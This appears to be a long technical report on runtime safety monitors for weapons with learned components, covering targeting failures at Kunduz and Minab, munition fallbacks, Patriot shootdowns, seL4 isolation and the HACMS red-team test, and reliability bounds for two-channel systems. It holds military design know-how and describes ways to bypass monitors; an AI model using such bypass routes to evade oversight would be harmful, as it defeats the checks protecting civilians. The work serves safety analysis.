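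An automated comparison with an outside source would have been more useful. The embassy's new address was not secret, so a program that checked the list against a current diplomatic directory could have found the discrepancy. Software could also have looked up the procurement agency's street address and compared the result with the officer's coordinates, but this second check would have needed better street data than the officer's maps, which identified neither building correctly.

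### Kunduz, 2015: the list never reached the crew

On 3 October 2015, a US AC-130 gunship fired for about half an hour on a hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. Central Command's investigation, published in redacted form the following April, found that the hospital was on the no-strike list but the crew did not have the list. They had taken off 69 minutes early to support troops on the ground, without the usual briefing on protected places. An equipment failure in flight then cut off their email and electronic messages.

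The intended target was a government building that the Taliban had seized. Troops on the ground gave the crew the correct coordinates, but the aircraft had moved to a wider orbit to avoid a missile threat, and at that distance its sensors pointed to an open field. The crew searched nearby for a building that fitted the description and settled on the hospital. About a minute before they fired, they radioed its coordinates to their headquarters at Bagram. Staff there had access to the no-strike list, but nobody realised that the coordinates matched an entry.

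A simple machine check would have been more likely to prevent this strike than either of the other two. A monitor on the aircraft, with the no-strike list loaded, would have found that the aim point was inside the hospital's footprint. A program at Bagram could have made the same match in a fraction of a second, but people took much longer. MSF reached an officer at Bagram by phone 12 minutes after the first shots, and headquarters took another 17 minutes to understand the mistake. By then the aircraft had stopped firing.

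Either program would have had to check where the guns were pointing. The coordinates from the ground were correct for the intended building, so a check on them would have passed.

A rule against firing without a current no-strike list would also have spared the hospital. But the crew had left early because they believed troops needed them, so the rule would have been unpopular that night, and commanders might have switched off any monitor that kept a gunship out of such a fight. Sending the list to the aircraft automatically before takeoff would have removed much of the conflict between following the rule and helping the troops.

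### Minab, 2026: the records described a military site

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck an elementary school in the town of Minab. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 teachers among the dead.

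Turse (2026) wrote in March, in *Pentagon Report*, that the military attributed the strike to a US "targeting error". The full investigation is not public. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* describes a plan to delay its release. Central Command had still not released it after nine months of war, according to Lebanon 24's *تقرير أميركي*, which summarises an article in The Atlantic. Most of the details come from officials who spoke anonymously, so the published report could change them.

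Officials told the Los Angeles Times that US records still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The school's land had once been part of a military compound, but by 2017 satellite images showed walls and entrances separating it from the base. Images from a year later showed a football pitch and play markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main target database. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that someone reviewed the building again in later years, but nobody corrected the database.

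A search for school codes would have missed a record with a military code, so checking the target against the resulting no-strike list would not have helped. The school needed its own entry. Under the 2015 instruction, staff were supposed to outline each protected facility on a military base separately, and to assume it was protected unless they could confirm otherwise. It is not clear from the public accounts whether anyone had made such an entry for this school. A geofence on the missiles would not have helped either, because they hit the place the planners had selected.

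An age limit on target records could have stopped the strike if nobody had been able to waive it. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, citing a CNN report, says the targeting systems already marked some records as out of date, but senior commanders approved some of those targets anyway to save time. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, adds from the same report that analysts had updated records for mobile and more threatening targets first and left fixed sites largely unverified.

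Software that refused expired records would have blocked strikes that relied on them, instead of only issuing those warnings. It might also have blocked a large part of the opening assault, in which US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Commanders under that pressure could have told their staff to extend the expiry dates. The software would have needed a safeguard against this, such as requiring a fresh image and a second analyst's signature to renew a record.

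Targeting experts quoted by NDTV suggest software could also check targets against public sites such as Google Maps and pass any anomalies to a person. That might have worked at Minab, where the school operated openly, but it would fail for a place missing from public maps. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven, the Palantir software that combines intelligence for targeting, to flag stale or inconsistent records. Officials did not know why the staff expected this, and Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data. According to a person familiar with the work, the company has since added a function that checks for reasons to disqualify a target and has caught some anomalies.

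A human review might have caught the error too. The Pentagon had cut Central Command's civilian harm team from ten people to one, and no one on the team examined the site before the strike. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that UN investigators found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed war crimes in the conflict. They also concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the target was military before striking the school, and that this failure "went beyond negligence".

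## What can a weapon safely fall back to?

When the monitor blocks an attack because a hospital is too close, the weapon is still in the air with a live warhead and a draining battery. Unlike Cofer's taxiing aircraft, it cannot stop. Each alternative requires something the weapon may lack, such as fuel or a radio link, and most can still hurt someone.

### Seven options

| Fallback | What it needs | Harm it can still cause |
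|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | A decision before launch or release | The target survives and may attack |
| Loiter | Fuel, a position fix and permitted airspace | A crash when the fuel runs out |
| Return | Fuel for the trip, a safe route and a way to land | An accident with a live warhead near friendly troops |
| Ask an operator | A working link, time and someone able to judge | A wrong answer, or a right one that arrives too late |
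| Divert to a chosen impact point | Steering, a position fix and clear ground | Death or injury to anyone who has moved there |
| Disarm | A fuze that can go back to safe | The impact of the airframe, and explosive left on the ground |
| Self-destruct | A working fuze and clear space around and below | Fragments and falling debris |

Loitering or asking an operator only postpones the decision, so the monitor must keep another fallback ready while the weapon waits, much as Black-Box Simplex always keeps a checked plan.

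That reserve runs down as the weapon flies. Suppose a loitering munition can fly for 60 minutes at 30 metres per second, and its launch site is 40 kilometres from the search area. The flight takes about 22 minutes each way, so the weapon has 16 minutes to search and must turn back by minute 38. If a wind of 10 metres per second blows from the launch site toward the search area, the weapon arrives in about 17 minutes but needs 33 to get home, and the search time falls to 10 minutes.

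In still air, a disposal point five kilometres from the search area stays within reach until minute 57. After that, the weapon can only disarm or destroy itself wherever it is. Some loitering munitions have no parachute or landing gear, so they cannot return to the launch site safely even with a full battery.

A disposal point is also map data, and like a no-strike list, it goes out of date. Planners should choose several points, preferably in open water or on closed military ranges. The monitor should check each one against the list of protected places, using the same margins it uses for a target.

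Whether a weapon should disarm or self-destruct depends on what is below it. Disarming is safer over a town, because a falling airframe endangers only the few people it might land on, while an exploding warhead endangers a whole street. Over open country, self-destruction is usually better because it leaves no live warhead for a farmer to find or an enemy to reuse.

### The last moment to abort

In a dive, the fallbacks become unavailable within seconds of one another. Suppose a munition dives at 60 degrees and 60 metres per second, and its wings can provide a net turning acceleration of twice gravity. It pulls out along an arc of radius *v*²/*a*, or 184 metres, and loses 184 × (1 − cos 60°) = 92 metres of height before it levels off. It descends at 52 metres per second, so it loses another 52 metres for every second the pull-out is delayed.

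| Action | Delay before it starts | Lowest height at which to begin | Time before impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator orders a pull-out | 3 s | 248 m | 4.8 s |
| Monitor orders a pull-out | 0.1 s | 97 m | 1.9 s |
| Monitor disarms the fuze | 0.2 s | 10 m | 0.2 s |

The operator's delay allows two seconds to react and one for the link. These heights include no clearance for buildings or trees, so a real design would need more height.

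An operator who notices a bus when the munition is at 200 metres is too late to make it pull out. Onboard software could still do so, but only if it recognised the bus. Below 97 metres, the only choice left is whether the warhead explodes. The operator's screen should show when the abort button will stop working, since otherwise people may approve a doubtful attack believing they can still call it off.

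An unguided bomb has no fallback after release because nothing on board can steer it. Ignoring air resistance, a bomb dropped from 5,000 metres falls for about 32 seconds. The last chance to abort is just before release, so the monitor has to run on the aircraft and finish every check by then. Some anti-aircraft shells destroy themselves after a set time, but the gunner cannot change that time once the shell has been fired.

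### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the objective is not a military one, that it has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Diakonia's *IHL principle of precautions in attack* explains that attackers cannot rely only on their earlier estimates of civilian harm and must take account of changes on the ground.

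An abort function helps with this duty only if someone or something notices the change and can still act on it. Suppose a commander launches a munition at an ammunition truck. Before the munition arrives, a school bus parks beside the truck, or the truck's crew surrenders, or the two governments announce a ceasefire. With a working link, an operator who learns of any of these events can abort the attack. Without a link, the weapon might detect the bus with its camera, but it is much less likely to recognize a surrender. It cannot detect a ceasefire, so even a working abort mechanism would not stop the attack in that case.

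Designers also have to decide what the weapon does when it loses its link to the operator. If it attacks unless an operator stops it, an enemy can prevent the operator from stopping it by jamming the link, whereas jamming stops the attack if the weapon needs continued approval. Requiring continued approval protects civilians better, but commanders may resist it where jamming is heavy, as they may resist strict limits on position error. With either design, the weapon must authenticate abort commands, or the enemy could send them.

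Article 57(2)(b) does not expressly require every weapon to be recallable, and armies have always fired shells that nobody can call back. But a shell lands soon after someone last checked the target. Suppose civilian vehicles come near a target at random, once every two hours on average. The chance that one arrives is about 0.6% during a shell's 40-second flight, but 53% if a munition attacks 90 minutes after the last human check.

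For a weapon without a link, a short time limit may therefore protect civilians more than an abort function would, because it caps how much can change and works without the weapon having to recognise anything.

### Treaty standards for mines and submunitions

States have already set numerical standards for weapon fallbacks in the rules on landmines. *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, distinguishes self-destruction, in which a mechanism destroys the mine, from self-deactivation, in which a part the mine needs, such as its battery, permanently runs out.

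The protocol's Technical Annex sets two limits for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance:

- No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days.
- With self-deactivation as a backup, no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days.

If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 may still be live after a month and up to ten after four months. The backup therefore has to disable at least 99% of the mines that the first mechanism misses. A battery that runs down can do this because it does not depend on the first mechanism. The explosive is still there, however, and a clearance team has to treat every mine it finds as dangerous.

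Verifying the standard also takes many tests. A manufacturer could show with 95% confidence that a mine design meets the 10% limit by testing 29 mines without a failure. For the one-in-1,000 limit, it would have to test about 3,000 and find none still active at the end.

States accepted weaker rules elsewhere in the protocol. An army may lay anti-personnel mines by hand without either feature if it fences, marks and monitors the area and clears the mines before leaving. Scattered mines of other types, such as anti-vehicle mines, need self-destruction or self-neutralisation (a mechanism that makes the mine inoperable), plus a backup, only "to the extent feasible". The annex also let states postpone compliance for up to nine years after the protocol took effect. Belarus invoked that provision in 2004, according to declarations in the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank.

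Field evidence casts doubt on reliability figures from tests. The US General Accounting Office reported in 2002 that a clearance contractor in Kuwait had found far more unexploded self-destructing American mines from the 1991 war than the Pentagon's figures implied. Those mines predated the protocol, so the finding does not show a violation. King, Dullum and Østern, writing for Norwegian People's Aid in 2007, examined Israeli M85 submunitions left in Lebanon after the 2006 war. These had self-destruct fuzes and had failed about 1% of the time in tests but around 10% in the field. A submunition must survive hitting the ground at speed before its backup can work, so the figure does not apply directly to mines. A loitering munition that disarms itself and crashes would face a similar shock.

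The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that scatter explosive submunitions, but its definition excludes some of them. *Definition of cluster munition and related terms* (2010) lists five conditions for one of these exclusions, all of which a weapon must meet. It must contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions, each weighing more than four kilograms and designed to detect and engage a single target object. Each submunition must also have an electronic self-destruction mechanism and an electronic self-deactivating feature.

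A fallback was therefore not enough to exempt a weapon. The drafters also wanted few submunitions, each seeking a particular object instead of covering an area. But these five conditions set no failure rate, and they don't require the object that a submunition detects to be a lawful target.

### When holding fire costs lives

An attacker whose weapon holds fire usually loses a target or some time, but if a weapon that protects people from incoming missiles holds fire, those people may die. The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and launches interceptors at those it classifies as threats. It has failed to stop real threats and has also fired at aircraft that were not threats. Patriot was highly automated in 2003, but engineers had programmed its classification rules by hand. Its record is therefore useful evidence about automated firing and fallbacks, but it cannot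 show how a neural network would fail.

In February 1991 a Patriot battery at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 Americans. A government report quoted by The Register (2004) traced the failure to software in the weapons control computer. A small timing error grew the longer the computer ran, and by then it had been running for about 100 hours.

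#### The Tornado

The opposite error came twelve years later. On 22 March 2003 a British Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait when Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Patriot crew sent a signal asking the aircraft to identify itself, received no reply and fired in self-defence, killing both airmen.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. The software's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, although the known threat from Iraq was much narrower. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave the aircrew no warning. The battery lacked the codes for a second identification method, and its communications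 equipment was still on its way from the United States. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

US Central Command's investigation concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed its procedures and rules of engagement, as DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had complied with the rules but counted those rules among the causes of the shootdown.

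#### The F/A-18

Commanders then put the launchers on standby, so that Patriot could track targets but not fire until someone had taken a second look. The precaution failed eleven days later. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the system for decades and led the Army's study of its operators after the shootdowns, explains how in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

On 2 April radio interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at the battalion's control centre ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, in which Patriot fires unless an operator stops it, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found no missile but did find a US Navy F/A-18, and the pilot died. According to Central Command's summary, in a press report reposted by the AI Incident Database, the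 battery and the control centre instead both mistook the jet itself for a missile.

Standby was a reasonable safe state, but leaving it was dangerous because a single order both ended the pause and released the weapon. Designers should require a new decision to fire after any return from standby.

Patriot operators could also abort an interceptor in flight, but an abort function is of little use if nobody doubts the software in the few seconds when aborting would help. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer for not aborting, saying he had enough evidence at the time. Hawley considers this hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

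#### Counting both errors

Patriot did well against real missiles in the same war. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot was defending, and that none of the nine caused damage or deaths. Holding fire was sometimes correct too. Central Command told Arms Control Today (*Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*) that crews had not fired at six other missiles because of where they were going to land.

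Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during those weeks, so the two mistaken shootdowns amount to about one for every 20,000 sorties, although many of the aircraft may never have come within Patriot's range. But US crews fired on only 11 tracks in the campaign, so the two mistakes made up 18% of their engagements. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, calls that rate unacceptable. A classifier that is rarely wrong can still produce a large share of bad shots when nearly everything in the sky is friendly.

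After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for that, and says the restriction in effect "took Patriot out of the fight". The restriction prevented further mistaken shots at the risk of letting a missile through, but luckily Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

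The Defense Science Board recommended more operator oversight and control, better identification equipment, and better information sharing between air defence systems. More operator control helps only if operators have grounds to disagree with the machine. Hawley's 2007 review found that operational tests had revealed classification errors before the war, but that this information was never included in the crews' training. He later concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is fully automated in practice.

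No fixed default can suit every defensive shot. Suppose a missile that gets through would kill ten people, and a mistaken shot would kill a two-person aircrew. To minimize expected deaths, the weapon's operators should fire if the chance that the track is a missile is above one in six. If the track might instead be an airliner carrying 200 people, that chance must be above 95%. Any default a designer chooses implies some such threshold, although the law does not reduce to this arithmetic.

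Air defenders still make both kinds of error. In the first days of the 2026 war with Iran, an Iranian drone got past US defences in Kuwait and killed six soldiers, according to MPR News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded U.S. defenses* (2026). Kuwaiti forces also shot down three American F-15Es by mistake, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* later reported that a Kuwaiti fighter was suspected, but CENTCOM had not confirmed this. If a fighter was responsible, the mistake was probably a pilot's and had little to do with automated firing.

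### Ranking fallbacks by phase

Designers should give the monitor a separate ranking for each phase of a mission, with the options that can be reversed first. For an attacking weapon such as the loitering munition above, a sensible ranking might be:

| Phase | First choice | Next | Last resort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Hold fire | None needed | None needed |
| Transit | Return | Divert to a disposal point | Self-destruct or disarm |
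| Search | Loiter and ask an operator | Return or divert | Self-destruct or disarm |
| Dive, while a pull-out is possible | Pull out, then loiter or return | Divert to a checked impact point | Disarm |
| Dive, after the last pull-out | Disarm | None | None |
| On the ground, unexploded | Self-deactivate | Report the position for clearance | None |

The monitor should switch to the next fallback in the table before the better one becomes unavailable, so it has to calculate the deadline for each fallback throughout the flight. During transit and search, the last resort is to self-destruct if the weapon is over clear ground and to disarm if it is over people.

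The right fallback also depends on why the monitor took over. If the monitor rejected one target because it was too close to a clinic, the weapon can reasonably go back to searching. If the learned component has repeatedly proposed targets outside the engagement zone, the weapon should return or divert.

A defensive weapon needs a different ranking of fallbacks for each type of threat. Against a track that might be an aircraft, the monitor should hold fire and keep tracking until the last moment an interceptor could still succeed. That delay would probably have saved the Tornado. Against a ballistic missile heading for a defended area, firing may be the better default when no operator can answer in time. Even then, a second sensor should confirm that the missile exists, because the interceptor that hit the F/A-18 was launched at a false track.

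## What does a proof of the envelope establish?

Whichever fallback a designer ranks first, it protects people only if the monitor works, and every proof that a monitor works has conditions attached. A certificate for the weapon should state those conditions together with the result:

A proof of the envelope establishes that the weapon will stay within its stated limits whatever the learned component outputs, provided that the vehicle model is accurate, the sensors stay within their stated errors, every check finishes on time, the maps and lists are correct, the hardware works, and no command can bypass the monitor.

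The final clause covers a badly trained network and even one that an enemy has tampered with, so a certifier does not have to examine the network. The remaining risk is that one of the theorem's conditions is false on a given mission. The theorem would still be true, but it would not apply to that mission, and the weapon might not stay inside its limits.

### Six conditions and the evidence for them

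| Condition | Evidence a certifier would want | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle model | Flight tests at every permitted speed, load and wind, with errors inside the assumed margin | A new warhead changes the weight |
| Sensors | Tested error limits and a second source with different weaknesses | Jamming |
| Timing | A calculated worst-case running time for each check on the actual processor | Another program holds up the monitor |
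| Data | Signed files with a last-verified date for each entry | A stale no-strike list |
| Hardware | Failure rates for the processor, control surfaces and fuze | A fin jams |
| No bypass | A list of every path to the controls and the fuze, with proof that each one goes through the monitor | Someone leaves a maintenance port open |

Engineers can prove much of what the timing and bypass conditions require, because both concern software and wiring that they control. The evidence for the other conditions comes mostly from tests, inspections and records. If each of the six conditions is false in one mission per 1,000, at least one may be false in up to six missions per 1,000, and improving the proof of the envelope would not lower that figure.

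Testers can check the vehicle model without waiting for the weapon to cross a boundary. Each time the monitor runs, it predicts every place the weapon could be by the next run, so testers can record how often the weapon ends up outside the predicted area. Even one such case, miles from any boundary, shows that the model or its error margin is wrong. The simplified equations behind Jäger's delivery robot would probably have failed this test early.

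Timing needs a calculated upper limit as well as measurements like those Nesti's team took on the pendulum, because cases slower than the measured maximum may still occur.

The hardware condition is easier to meet if a failed monitor blocks the attack. A designer can make the fuze require a continuous signal from the monitor before it arms, so that a power failure leaves the warhead safe. This does not work for a geofence, because an aircraft whose monitor has failed is still flying and something has to steer it.

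Some monitors also use numbers that engineers took from tests, such as a confidence score below which the fallback takes over. Zheng and colleagues caution that a threshold estimated from testing is not a formal guarantee. This is still true when the code that contains the threshold has been proved.

### Closing every path around the monitor

The bypass condition concerns what the learned component can reach. In *Separation and Integration in MILS*, Rushby (2008) explains the principle with a device that takes messages from a private network, encrypts their contents and sends them out on a public one, leaving the addresses readable so that the public network can deliver them. If the whole device runs as ordinary software on one processor, any part of that software, including the operating system, could leak a message. An evaluator would have to examine all of it to establish the simple property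 that no message leaks.

Rushby divides the device into four parts: a receiver, a sender, an encryption unit and a small filter that passes addresses. Data can get from the receiver to the sender only through the encryption unit or the filter, so the receiving and sending software needs no proof, however complicated it is. The evaluator can concentrate on the encryption unit, the filter and whatever keeps the parts separate.

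In a weapon, the learned component would send its proposals to the monitor and have no other route to the control surfaces or the fuze. The software that moves the control surfaces would need restrictions too. Rushby points out that if the sending software could read all of the filter's memory, it could pick up data the filter had not yet checked. Similarly, a weapon's control software should be able to read the commands the monitor has approved, but not those awaiting approval.

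#### The seL4 kernel

Separate computers are the simplest way to keep parts apart, but they add weight and cost. When programs share a computer, they are separated by the kernel, the core of the operating system, which decides what memory and devices each program may use. seL4 is a kernel of about 10,000 lines of C, small enough for researchers to prove that it behaves as its specification requires.

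*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes two further proofs that matter for a monitor. One shows that no program on seL4 can gain more access than the system's access policy gives it, and the other shows that no program can change data that the policy does not let it change. A hacked target recogniser therefore could not rewrite the geofence or delete a hospital from the no-strike list, provided the policy was right. Researchers have also calculated worst-case running times for the kernel, which helps with the timing condition. None of this proves that the monitor itself is correct, and seL4 would still protect a monitor that had the wrong map.

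#### What the red team found

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested this approach in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). One of the test aircraft was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. In 2013 DARPA hired a red team, professional hackers who look for weaknesses in a system, to attack the original version. They gained enough control to crash the helicopter or send it anywhere they chose.

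Boeing's engineers then rebuilt the mission computer's software, which had been one large application running on Linux. They first moved it, unchanged, into a virtual machine on top of seL4. The move didn't make the software safer, but it let them split the application into isolated pieces and rewrite the most important ones as small separate programs. They left the camera software in its own Linux virtual machine and expected it to have security holes.

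In February 2017 the rebuilt helicopter flew around hills in Arizona with a safety pilot on board. During the flight it was under attack from rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick. The red team had all the code and documentation, and DARPA's researchers had given them full control of the camera's virtual machine. The attack compromised some subsystems but did not affect the aircraft's safe operation, and the pilot never touched the controls.

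This is good evidence for the bypass condition because it started from the assumption that one component was already hostile. A certifier could test a weapon the same way, by replacing its neural network with software written to defeat the monitor.

A second HACMS team used three engineers over 18 months to build the first release of an autopilot for a small drone. Pike (2016) reports in *Hints for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical System Design* that a red team with full access, including the source code, mostly failed to find vulnerabilities. The red team may still have found some, and a failed search is weaker evidence than a proof.

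#### What isolation leaves out

The attackers inside the camera's virtual machine could still send false data to the mission manager, the program that directs the flight. The mission manager checks that data but may not catch false data that is plausible. The researchers' argument that the whole aircraft was secure was also partly informal, because their proofs did not cover every kind of communication between programs. Their approach works best for properties that the arrangement of the parts can enforce, such as which programs may send commands to the flight computer, but no arrangement can guarantee that a camera has correctly identified a tank.

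Pike describes other ways to bypass a monitor, which a proof may not cover. One drone stored uploaded waypoints in a fixed block of memory without checking how many there were, so a long flight plan could overwrite the memory after that block. A geofence file with too many corners could cause the same error in a carelessly written monitor. The open-source ArduPilot autopilot let users replace its software over the radio link, a feature an attacker could also use.

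Pike had no solution for the tools that turn source code into a finished program. GNU Make, which most embedded-systems developers use for this, has about 25,000 lines of code. He compared building verified software with such a tool to putting a skyscraper on quicksand. A certifier would therefore want evidence that the program in the weapon is the one engineers proved correct.

### Interlocks in existing standards

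Certifiers already trust independent interlocks around equipment they cannot fully verify. ASTM F3269, the standard Cofer's team followed for its taxiing aircraft, applies to aircraft with functions too complex to assure in the usual way. The developer must provide strong evidence for the monitor, the switch and the recovery functions, but can provide weaker evidence for the complex function. The 2017 first edition covered uncrewed aircraft, and a 2021 revision extended it to aircraft generally. The standard covers flight behaviour and gives no rules for when a weapon may attack.

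The fuze is a much older example from weapons engineering. MIL-STD-1316, the US military's safety standard for fuze design, requires at least two independent safety features, each able to prevent accidental arming. Different physical conditions must release them, and at least one of those conditions must occur only after launch has begun. In an artillery shell, the two conditions can be the violent acceleration in the barrel and the spin the barrel gives the shell. A shell in a crate that falls off a truck may undergo a shock, but it will not spin thousands of times a minute. The standard allows at most a one in a million chance that the safety system fails before the arming sequence starts.

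A fuze therefore does not depend on the software that chose the target, and a designer could add the monitor as another interlock that keeps the warhead safe until the monitor approves the aim point. But the fuze's traditional features mainly protect the people who handle and launch the weapon, and they allow it to arm once it is a safe distance from its launcher. An interlock that protects a hospital has to work until impact, and it depends on a calculated position, which is easier to get wrong than a measurement of acceleration in a gun barrel.

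### Multiplying two failure rates

If no command can bypass the monitor, the weapon breaks a limit only if the learned component proposes a bad command and the monitor lets it through. Suppose the component proposes one bad command per 100 missions and the monitor misses one bad command in 10,000. If the two failures are independent, both happen in one in a million missions (1/100 × 1/10,000).

Now suppose that both use the same position sensor, and that a sensor fault disables the monitor in 1% of the cases where the component proposes a bad command. The joint rate becomes

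1/100 × (1/100 + 99/100 × 1/10,000) ≈ 1/10,000.

The shared sensor makes violations about 100 times as frequent, although the monitor's software is as good as before.

Measuring the monitor's miss rate is also hard. To show with 95% confidence that it misses no more than one bad command in 10,000, testers would need it to block about 30,000 in a row. At one bad command per 100 missions, collecting that many would take three million missions, so testers would have to create the bad commands themselves. These might not resemble the ones the network produces in combat.

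#### A channel that may be perfect

Two complicated programs tend to fail on the same inputs, even if they share no parts, because some inputs are harder than others. As Littlewood and Rushby (2012) explain in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, two programs that each fail once in 1,000 demands will therefore generally fail together more than once in a million demands. They found a way to avoid this problem when one of the programs is very simple.

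Their example is Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults. Assessors required it to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so its engineers might reasonably claim it has no design faults.

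Littlewood and Rushby replace the simple channel's miss rate with the probability that it contains any dangerous fault. They prove that

probability of failure ≤ *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub>,

where *p*<sub>A</sub> is the chance that the complicated channel fails on a given demand and *p*<sub>B</sub> is the chance that the simple channel is imperfect. If the simple channel is perfect, the two cannot fail together. If it is imperfect, they assume the worst, which is that it fails every time the complicated one does. Whether it has a fault does not depend on how hard today's demand is, so the two probabilities can be multiplied without assuming that the channels' failures are independent.

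A channel is "perfect" if it will never fail dangerously in use. A proof of correctness makes perfection more likely but does not guarantee it, because the engineers may have proved that the channel meets the wrong requirement.

The difference between a miss rate and a chance of imperfection matters for a fleet. Over 10,000 missions, the learned component in the example would propose about 100 bad commands. If the monitor misses one in 10,000 at random, there is about a 1% chance that one of them gets through. If there is instead a one in 10,000 chance that the monitor is imperfect, the fleet will almost certainly have no violations, but an imperfect monitor could allow 100, because every weapon carries the same fault. The expected number of violations is 0.01 in both cases. In the second case, unlike the first, a commander who sees one violation should ground the fleet.

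#### Shared causes and hostile conditions

Littlewood and Rushby add a term *C* for faults that affect both channels, such as a broken shared sensor or a mistaken requirement. The bound becomes approximately *C* + *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub>. British assessors usually reject claims that a whole system's failure probability is below about one in 10,000 or one in 100,000, and Littlewood and Rushby suggest one in 100,000 as a cautious value for *C*.

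With *p*<sub>A</sub> at 1/100 and *p*<sub>B</sub> at 1/10,000, the total is 11 in a million, and ten of those come from the shared causes. Making the monitor ten times less likely to be imperfect would reduce the total only to 10.1 in a million. At that stage, a designer should spend money on a second position source before spending more on the proof. *C* may also be higher for a weapon than for a reactor, because a weapon's two channels often share an airframe, a power supply and a position estimate.

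The figure for *p*<sub>A</sub> is even less certain. Littlewood and Rushby say testing can provide good evidence for failure rates down to about one in 10,000, but only if test cases occur as often as they do in real operation. An enemy who learns what confuses the network will make those cases more common. To cover any output of the learned component, as the certificate at the start does, a designer has to set *p*<sub>A</sub> to 1. The bound is then *C* + *p*<sub>B</sub>, or about one in 9,000 with these figures. Anyone claiming the lower figure also needs evidence that the network usually behaves well.

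A channel added to stop the system can also stop it unnecessarily, and Littlewood and Rushby analyse these failures separately. An unnecessary shutdown at a power station interrupts the electricity supply, but a weapon that destroys itself may hurt someone below.

### Checking that something is there

These calculations also require a monitor that can measure what it checks. Position and speed are relatively easy to measure, but some limits depend on what is in front of the weapon. Researchers working on self-driving cars have found a way to check part of a neural network's vision with a much simpler program.

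*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reviews four fatal crashes of vehicles under automated control. In three, the vehicle did not detect a truck or a roadside crash cushion in its path. In the fourth, the software kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and so ignored the pedestrian's presence.

A car can avoid hitting an object without classifying it. Avoiding a truck, a wall and a pedestrian one by one is mathematically the same as avoiding all the ground they occupy, so the monitor only has to find which ground is occupied. An error that makes an obstacle seem closer than it is delays the car but does not cause a collision with that obstacle.

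Their monitor uses a laser scanner and an existing geometric program that compares the slopes between neighbouring laser points. These slopes are nearly flat along a road and steep where a beam hits an upright object. The researchers proved how tall an obstacle at a given distance must be for the program to detect it. From that distance and the car's braking ability, they calculate a speed at which the car can always stop in time.

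The proof assumes that every laser beam that hits something solid returns a signal, and that nobody deliberately attacks the scanner. Smoke, dust, fog or rain can break the first assumption. Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze shortens the scanner's range tenfold and dense fog a hundredfold. For a scanner with a range of 75 m and a car that brakes at 5 m/s² without delay, haze cuts the safe speed from 27 m/s to less than 9 m/s. In dense fog, the range would be under a metre, and the method would not work at all because the scanner's lowest beam first reaches the road 6.7 m away. A monitor that relied on a laser scanner would have similar trouble over a smoky battlefield.

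#### Perception Simplex and Synergistic Simplex

In 2026 Bansal and colleagues compared this design with their newer one, Synergistic Simplex, in a driving simulator. To simulate the network failing to detect a parked obstacle, they recorded its commands on an empty road and replayed them with the obstacle in place. They ran each design ten times with the obstacle in the car's lane and ten times with it in the next lane.

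| Arrangement | Collisions, obstacle in lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

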